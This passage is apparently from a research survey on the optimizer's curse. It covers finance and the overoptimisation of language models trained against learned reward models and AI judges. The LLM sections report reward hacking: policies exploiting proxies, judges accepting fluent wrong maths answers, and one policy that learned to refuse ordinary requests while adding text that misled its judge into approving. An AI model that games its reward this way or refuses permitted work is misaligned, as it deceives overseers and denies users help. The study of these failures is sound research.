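| 10 | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 150 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 190 | 0.3% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

Adding assets lowers the true risk until there are about half as many assets as periods. After that the true risk rises, while the forecast keeps falling towards zero. With 190 assets, the optimised portfolio is riskier than one chosen from ten. Because the assets are identical, equal weights are the best choice, and the last column shows how much risk the optimiser adds by fitting noise.

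Shepard concludes from results like these that if two managers hold the same portfolio and have the same data, but only one chose the portfolio for its low measured risk, that manager should forecast a higher risk. This follows if the correction averages over all the samples the managers might have seen. A Bayesian with an accurate prior would make the same forecast for both managers, because their data and portfolios are the same. But Basak and colleagues show that the very wide priors common in finance remove only about half the bias. With 100 assets and 200 periods, such a prior raises the volatility forecast from 7.1% to about 10%, while the true volatility is 14.1%.

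Tests on real returns show a similar pattern. Shepard built portfolios of 10 to 100 US stocks from ten years of daily data ending in April 2009. The usual risk forecasts were much too low for optimised portfolios but not for random portfolios of the same stocks, so the optimisation caused the error. Professional managers usually reduce the number of estimates with a *factor model*, which explains the correlations among thousands of stocks by common influences such as country and industry. In a test with MSCI Barra's global factor model, estimated from 156 weeks of returns, the optimised portfolios were still about twice as volatile as forecast.

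Basak and colleagues built portfolios of 200 large US stocks to follow the S&P 500 index as closely as possible. With three years of daily data, the forecast volatility of the gap between portfolio and index was 0.94%, and the realised figure was 1.46%. The ratio of realised to forecast volatility was therefore 1.55, compared with 1.36 from the formula, perhaps because real returns are not normal and independent. With a three-factor model, the forecast was 1.64% and the realised figure 1.93%. The factor model gave a more accurate forecast, but its portfolio followed the index less closely, so an accurate forecast is not enough to show that the investor chose well.

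### Optimising without an optimiser

A portfolio can be subject to this bias even if nobody runs an optimisation program. *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, an undated note by MacRae and Watkins hosted by Royal Holloway, University of London, compares choosing a portfolio to running a golf tournament. Each possible portfolio is like a golfer, and its measured risk is its score. The winner was probably lucky as well as good. Managers who pick investments that look conservative are selecting portfolios in the same way.

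MacRae and Watkins worry most about traders at banks. A trader whose bonus depends on profits and whose employer limits the estimated risk of each position will look for trades with high expected returns and low estimated risk. Many traders doing this act together as a powerful optimiser, in effect searching for errors in the bank's risk model. If the model underestimates the risk of one kind of trade, many traders may make that trade at once. MacRae and Watkins therefore advise banks never to rely only on limits based on historical risk.

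Their most extreme example uses five years of monthly returns on 50 currencies. The portfolio with the lowest measured risk had large holdings of French francs and Norwegian kroner, offset by bets against the Maltese pound and other currencies. Its volatility was 0.26% in the original data but 7.43% in later data. The portfolio with the highest measured risk went only from 51% to 52%, so a general rise in currency volatility can't explain the first portfolio's increase. But changes in exchange-rate policy might have made some of the hedges fail. This is also a single case, with only 60 months of data for 50 currencies.

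### Positions optimised under a risk measure

The limits that MacRae and Watkins criticise usually apply to *Value at Risk* (VaR). A position should lose more than its 99% VaR only 1% of the time. The main alternative is *expected shortfall*, the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 2.5%. International bank capital rules have replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, while the European Union's insurance rules use VaR.

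Earlier research had favoured VaR in one respect, because a few extreme losses barely affect the VaR of a fixed position but can change its expected shortfall a great deal. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, point out that positions don't stay fixed, because firms choose them with the required measure in mind. When a firm minimises a risk measure using a slightly wrong model of its losses, the true risk of the chosen position should still be close to the calculated risk. They prove that this generally fails for VaR and generally holds for expected shortfall.

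VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. The cheapest way to reduce it is to accept very large losses in the worst 1% of cases and use the money saved to reduce losses in the other 99%. If a firm can take unlimited positions, it can make its VaR as low as it likes by accepting ever larger losses in that 1%. Even with limits, the best position under VaR has a jump in losses exactly at the threshold, so a tiny error in the probabilities can put the large losses on the wrong side of it.

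One of the cases in Wang (2021), *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, shows how large the effect can be. A firm believes that its loss follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which gives a 1% chance of a loss above 4.6. It can insure any part of the loss, but cover costs more for the outcomes in which the loss is larger, and the firm can afford only half of the full cost. The solution for each measure is as follows:

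| What the firm minimises | Position chosen | Calculated risk | True risk if the mean loss is 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | Losses capped at 0.77, except the largest 1%, which it keeps in full | 0.77 | 4.65 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | Practically all losses capped at 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

With a mean of 1.01, the chance of a loss above 4.6 is about 1.05% instead of 1%. This raises the first firm's VaR to 4.65, the same as it would be with no insurance. The firm that minimised expected shortfall has no such jump near its threshold, so the same error makes practically no difference.

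Wang suggests that some banks held positions of this kind before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2006, UBS staff noticed that the bank's risk systems treated top-rated securities built from bundles of debt as almost riskless, even though these securities paid extra interest. The bank decided to keep them, and its holdings grew more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. As predicted, the position offered a steady gain with a small chance of a very large loss. But the example can't show how much of the growth came from the risk measure, since the bank's staff may also have believed the securities were safe.

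The proof for expected shortfall assumes a limit on how heavy the tail of the true losses can be. Some models of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures, have tails so heavy that the average loss is infinite. Expected shortfall is then infinite too, and Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimising an estimate of it from historical data may be as problematic as minimising VaR.

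## Controlled experiments: language models optimised against learned reward models

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges, and most later experiments copy their design.

They drew prompts from a broad collection of written instructions, sampled pairs of answers from a language model, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They scaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero and one unit was one standard deviation. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

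### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. The gold score closely followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The $\alpha$ term is the gain from optimisation, and the $\beta$ term is the harm, which eventually grows faster. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite.

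Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gold score there is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, which are illustrative values, not fitted ones. The gold score for best-of-n then peaks at 1, when $d=2$ (4 nats). Solving $\ln n-(n-1)/n=4$ gives $n \approx 147$ samples.

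| Samples (n) | KL divergence in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Any number of samples between 50 and 500 gives a gold score within about 2% of the peak, and losing the whole gain takes 24 million samples. With coefficients like these, the compute needed for sampling would stop most people long before best-of-n did serious harm.

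Reinforcement learning does not slow down in this way, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The peak is also harder to predict. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the peak is at 55 nats, and if it is 3.5, the peak is at 148. A designer who misjudges the ratio slightly could stop much too early or much too late.

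Plotting the gold score against the proxy score, rather than against KL divergence, makes the two methods look more alike. In this comparison, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score peaked somewhat higher.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, while $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically as the proxies grew. A lower $\beta$ makes the peak later and higher. Gao and colleagues think the $\beta$ term mostly reflects extremal failure, which would mean that larger proxies extrapolate better.

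More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons made a large difference. Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of size.

The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments covered only these two sizes, so they are weak evidence about much larger policies.

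The KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping the training early, and a designer without a gold model doesn't know when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

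### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective in reverse. In that solution, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the penalty coefficient and not the constant in the curves above. One can therefore start from any policy and work out the scores for which it would be the best one:

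$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

DPO replaces the reward model's score with this expression in the formula that predicts which answer a person will prefer. It then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined whether overoptimisation also occurs in methods with no reward model. They tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold model to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

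With all three methods, the models' win rate against the human summaries rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak penalties usually peaked after training on a quarter of the data. They had seen each comparison at most once by then, so repeated examples can't explain the decline. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

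The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the curve includes a logarithm.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparisons that only weakly constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives the first two equal probability. Two people compare those two answers and disagree. The DPO objective depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities and is optimal when they are equal. It therefore scores a policy that gives each of them 50% the same as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real prompts have far more possible answers than any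 dataset covers. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data.

With DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied scores on the comparisons was almost unrelated to the quality of the resulting summaries. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

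### How much optimisation the data can support

A designer who is about to optimise a policy usually knows how many comparisons went into the reward model, and would like to know how far that allows the policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law for this. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

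$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

Their model has a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards come independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers admissible. For $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, the dataset records which answer is better. The reference policy ignores reward, so it earns the average. A policy that uses the data can improve on this average by at most

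$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the budget and the data separately. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Let $f$ be the chosen answer's reward above the mean, multiplied by some positive number $t$. Because the rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so

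$$t\Delta\;\le\;K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The proof handles the data by counting answers. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns only the average reward. Of the answers in the dataset, at most $2pM$ are admissible for a typical prompt, and even a policy that had their exact rewards could do no better than choose the highest. The highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average. Setting $N = 2pM + 1$, where the extra one counts the option of choosing an answer outside the dataset, gives the second half of the bound.

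A simple procedure comes close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers once, then ranking the answers. This is far fewer answers than the $2M$ in the bound, but the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is still half that of $2M$. For large datasets and budgets, the guaranteed gain is therefore smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. Aouad and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

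The budget half of the bound is linear in $d$, which matches the initial rise of the best-of-n curve. The data half implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 nats to the useful budget, whether the designer starts with a thousand or a million. In best-of-n, KL divergence is close to $\ln n-1$, so 2.3 more nats allow ten times as many samples, and $n$ can grow in proportion to the data. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so the number of nats is a poor guide to the amount of optimisation.

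Under the theorem, the best policy also stops improving, but gets no worse, once the divergence budget exceeds what the data can support. This is because the theorem allows the policy to make ideal use of the data, as Smith and Winkler's Bayesian analyst does. A decline requires a proxy that gives unjustifiably high scores to answers unlike those in its data. The warning that a larger budget risks overoptimisation therefore rests on experiments, and the theorem only suggests where the risk might begin.

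In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total. They also used smaller datasets with fewer prompts, the smallest having two prompts and 600 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy could reach with best-of-n. In a second version, they reweighted the sampled answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ to imitate ideal reinforcement learning.

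The table gives the share of the variation in peak gold score that each type of curve explained across ten dataset sizes. In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
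| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to the amount of data or its square root, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\ln M$ and $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles $\ln M$, and over that range $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is almost a linear function of $\ln M$. The two curves fit equally well for the smallest proxy, although statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

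The fit supports the shape of the law more strongly than the explanation behind it. The theorem assumes that a policy has no information about answers outside the dataset, but the experiment's test prompts were all new, so almost none of the candidate answers were in the dataset and the proxies succeeded by generalising from other answers. The theorem represents generalisation only through the fraction $p$. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

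### Retraining the reward model

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies for this practice. Suppose each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ with a fresh reward model and the same constants. Adding up the gains gives

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

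Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score. Under the formula, the peak also occurs at $k$ times the original $d$ and is $k$ times as high. This can't continue for long as $k$ grows, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies with 70 million and 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Retraining greatly reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it in any setting, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

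Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though part of that advantage must come from having more data. A variant that used only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data in the fourth round than in the first. Comparisons of the policy's recent answers are therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of its original answers.

The results gave less support to the steady progress that the formula describes. The most reliable approach was to reset the policy to the reference policy at the start of every round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, it overoptimised early and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a new reward model each time. Long optimisation had made its answers less varied, so there was little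 to choose from in later rounds.

### Errors that the gold model shares

Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, it chose "A sponge". With 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages vehicles. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95, and the gold score rose from 0.48 to 0.55. The experiment therefore recorded a small improvement, although most people would consider the second answer worse.

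One riddle proves little about averages over thousands of prompts, but it illustrates a weakness of the design, which measures only the errors that the proxy makes and the gold model doesn't. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training on an AI judge's verdicts, where the reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shared errors hid the failure completely. The gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that writes out its reasoning before grading an answer from 0 to 9. The proxies were smaller language models trained to imitate its grades. When the proxies gave a grade directly, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

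Other proxies learned to reproduce the gold model's written reasoning as well as its grades. Policies trained against these proxies kept improving their gold scores until the end of training, which was success by the experiment's own measure. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving of the refusal. The approach also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time.

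This seems to have happened because the 8-billion-parameter reasoning proxy copied the gold model's reasoning and picked up its particular weaknesses, so answers that wrongly earned high scores from the proxy also earned them from the gold model. High agreement between the two models does not explain the result. The reasoning proxy had an agreement score of 89.3 out of 100 on ordinary answers, but a larger proxy that graded directly, using written criteria from the gold model, scored 89.7 and still produced the usual rise and fall. Reasoning proxies that were not trained on the gold model's reasoning also produced it.

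Human raters could also share a reward model's errors. Labellers who prefer confident answers to correct ones will also overrate a policy that has learned to sound confident. Using human raters instead of a gold model therefore removes one source of shared error but not this one. But people don't share all of a reward model's errors. As Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against an early version of their reward model, human readers at first preferred the resulting summaries more, then less.

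In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold model that was closer to human judgement. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories by Reddit users, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and it picked that story in 79% of new pairs. Their proxies were *generative reward models*, which are language models that take two stories and generate a verdict on which is better. Some generated only the verdict, and others generated written reasoning first. The proxies had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, far more than those of Wolf and colleagues.

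At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only proxies did. But the policies trained on the verdict-only proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Long training could also cancel the benefit of a better proxy. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy on the gold model's labels raised its agreement with them from 60% to 83%. The policy that learned from this trained proxy reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, the policy that learned from the untrained proxy had a rating of 542.

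Reasoning may not explain the difference between the two kinds of proxy. Raychev and colleagues trained them by different methods, and the gold model gave only verdicts, so the verdict-only proxies may have shared more of its tendencies. A small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. It is safer to conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how a reward model will perform under optimisation, as Rafailov and colleagues also found for DPO.

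All of these proxies are small by current standards. Larger ones did better in most of the experiments, which suggests that overoptimisation would set in later with the reward models that leading developers can afford. But those developers' policies would also be more capable, and nobody has measured these curves for a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model.

### Tests with known answers

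School mathematics problems have correct answers, so an experiment that uses them needs no gold model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on such problems. The reward came from a language model that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 new problems after 150 training steps.

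| Judge | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but the answers did not get better. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge improved by more than four percentage points at any stage. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the true reward, so only its losses, and not its failure to improve, are evidence of a fault in the judges.

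Wang points out that this differs from the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which optimisation first helps and then hurts. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common. With a weak judge, accuracy fell without rising first. The most convincing wrong answers were fluent solutions with a single slip. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

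Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were harder to fool after it. Initial accuracy was a better predictor here than it was for Raychev and colleagues, perhaps because these judges ranged from poor to fairly good, but it was still only a rough guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one came to accept 37% of the wrong answers that it would have rejected before training, and another, from a different model family, came to accept 85%.

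## Track records: trading strategies chosen by past performance

A backtest calculates what a trading rule would have earned on past prices. An analyst can backtest thousands of rules on one price history and keep the best. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best one will look good even if every rule is worthless.

### The best of many worthless rules

Suppose a rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero and its returns are normal and independent over time. Its annual Sharpe ratio, measured over $y$ years, then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt y$. Reducing this noise requires more years of data; using daily instead of monthly returns doesn't help.

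Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of $N$ independent worthless rules:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt y}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $\gamma\approx0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability $p$. With ten rules and one year of data, the two $\Phi^{-1}$ values are 1.28 and 1.79, so the best rule has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57, which many investors would be very happy with.

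Solving the formula for $y$ gives the *minimum backtest length*, the number of years needed to keep the expected best Sharpe ratio from exceeding a chosen level. The last column of the table uses a level of 1.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | Expected best, 5 years | Minimum backtest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
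| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 years |

A backtest of the minimum length can still mislead, because the best of the worthless rules will often exceed its expected Sharpe ratio of 1. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient. They also point out that the number of rules grows quickly as settings are added. A strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and if all of them are worthless, the best still has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.6 on a year of data.

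Real searches usually involve overlapping rules, which are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that would trigger an exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search gave a probability of under 1% that the true ratio was below zero. The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules and 1.27 for 100. Many of the combinations trade on nearly the same days, so an analyst has to estimate how many independent rules they are equivalent to before using the formula.

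In these examples the search produces a false forecast, but the only loss is the cost of trading, because the chosen rule earns zero on average, like all the others. Bailey and colleagues argue that real searches often do more harm. They simulated 1,000 random series of profits and adjusted each to have the same total gain. The series with the best first halves then had the worst second halves, which is unavoidable when the totals are equal. They found the same pattern in series that tend to drift back to a fixed level. They conclude that, without controls for overfitting, "good backtest performance is an indicator of negative future results". That holds only if a strategy's past profits tend to reverse, and the simulations can't establish how often this happens with real strategies.

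### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the formula into a test of a single backtest. As Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, sets it out, the analyst first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless trials would be expected to have:

$$SR_0=\sqrt V\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

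$V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The second step measures how far the chosen strategy exceeds this threshold, allowing for the length of the record and the shape of its returns:

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of returns, and the Sharpe ratios are per period, not annual. The skewness $s$ is negative for strategies with occasional large losses, and the kurtosis $k$ is high for strategies with many extreme returns. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which makes a good record less convincing. The usual standard is a result of at least 0.95.

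Gencay applied this test to strategies written by an AI agent. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, composed 100 strategies for trading large US companies, and the system backtested them on 2017–2021. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding equal amounts of all the stocks. With 102 recorded trials, the threshold was 1.21. Over five years, the best strategy exceeded it by about $(1.69-1.21)\sqrt5=1.07$ standard errors, which gives a deflated ratio of 0.86. The strategy failed the test, and in 2022–2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, against 0.60 for holding the stocks.

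The test depends on an honest count of the trials, which few investors ever see. It also can't detect a backtest that uses information from the future. Gencay deliberately included a rule that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and received the maximum score of 1.00. Failing the test doesn't prove that a strategy is worthless, because it takes about 11 years of new data to clearly distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero.

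### From backtest to live trading

Luck in the backtest is only one reason a strategy may do worse afterwards. Markets change, and a backtest may leave out trading costs. Other investors may also copy the strategy, bidding up what it buys until little profit is left. The timing of the decline helps to tell these causes apart, because if the backtest was inflated, performance should drop as soon as new data arrive, whereas copying can't begin until other people learn of the strategy.

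Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 strategies that users had developed on Quantopian, an online platform for amateur and professional traders. Each had at least six months of later results. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, and the gap between the two was larger when developers had run more backtests.

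The first result is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because a Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The link between the number of backtests and the gap is better evidence, since the noise from short later records doesn't depend on how hard a developer searched.

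In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied strategies that investment banks sell to institutions. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the 215 strategies, from 15 banks, had a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtest and 0.31 live. The median fall was 73%. The strategies follow fixed rules, so a manager's later decisions can't explain the decline. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) adds that the backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. Only 18 strategies did better live, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios.

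The 2008–09 crash might have caused some of the fall, but the median fall was still 62% when Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before launch with the three years after. The Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies also fell by 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest, as expected if complexity gives a designer more settings to search. Survivorship bias may hide some of the fall. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on Risk.net, reports a 90% fall for strategies that banks had since retired.

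These results clearly show that the strategies performed worse live than in their backtests. They are weaker evidence that searching harder made investors worse off, because a strategy with a very high backtested Sharpe ratio can lose more of it than a modest strategy does and still earn more. The median live Sharpe ratio was also positive, which doesn't fit a general rule that good backtests precede losses.

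A larger study, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), points to market conditions at launch. It followed 1,726 strategies from ten banks and asset managers. With every strategy scaled to 10% volatility, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. A strategy that returned ten percentage points more than another before launch returned only 1.4 points more afterwards. That advantage fell to 0.3 points when Liu measured live returns against those of similar strategies, such as other momentum strategies. The backtests therefore mostly predicted the performance of a whole style of investing.

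Strategies launched after their style had done unusually badly improved by 0.8 points on average, while those launched after it had done unusually well lost about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Liu interprets the losses as the end of favourable market conditions. If banks launch products in whichever style has just done well, they are choosing the style by its recent luck, which is a kind of selection on noise even if nobody has tuned the individual strategy. Liu found little sign of crowding, since strategies launched alongside many similar ones didn't decline more on average.

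Trading costs can't explain the fall in Liu's study, which measured returns before costs in both periods, but they matter greatly for some other strategies. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies of trading by language models, cites a reproduction of one system whose Sharpe ratio over a year was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

### Predictors before and after publication

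Academic journals provide a way to separate luck from copying. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) collected 97 characteristics that published papers had linked to future stock returns, such as a company's size or its recent share performance. For most of them, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the most favourable values and bet against the fifth with the least favourable. Over the years the original papers studied, these portfolios earned 0.58% a month on average.

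A paper typically appeared 56 months after its data ended. Data from those months were not used in the original search, so they should not reflect luck from that search, but most investors had not yet read the paper.

| Period | Change in monthly return | Share of original return |
|---|---|---|
| After the sample, before publication | −0.150 points | −26% |
| After publication | −0.337 points | −58% |

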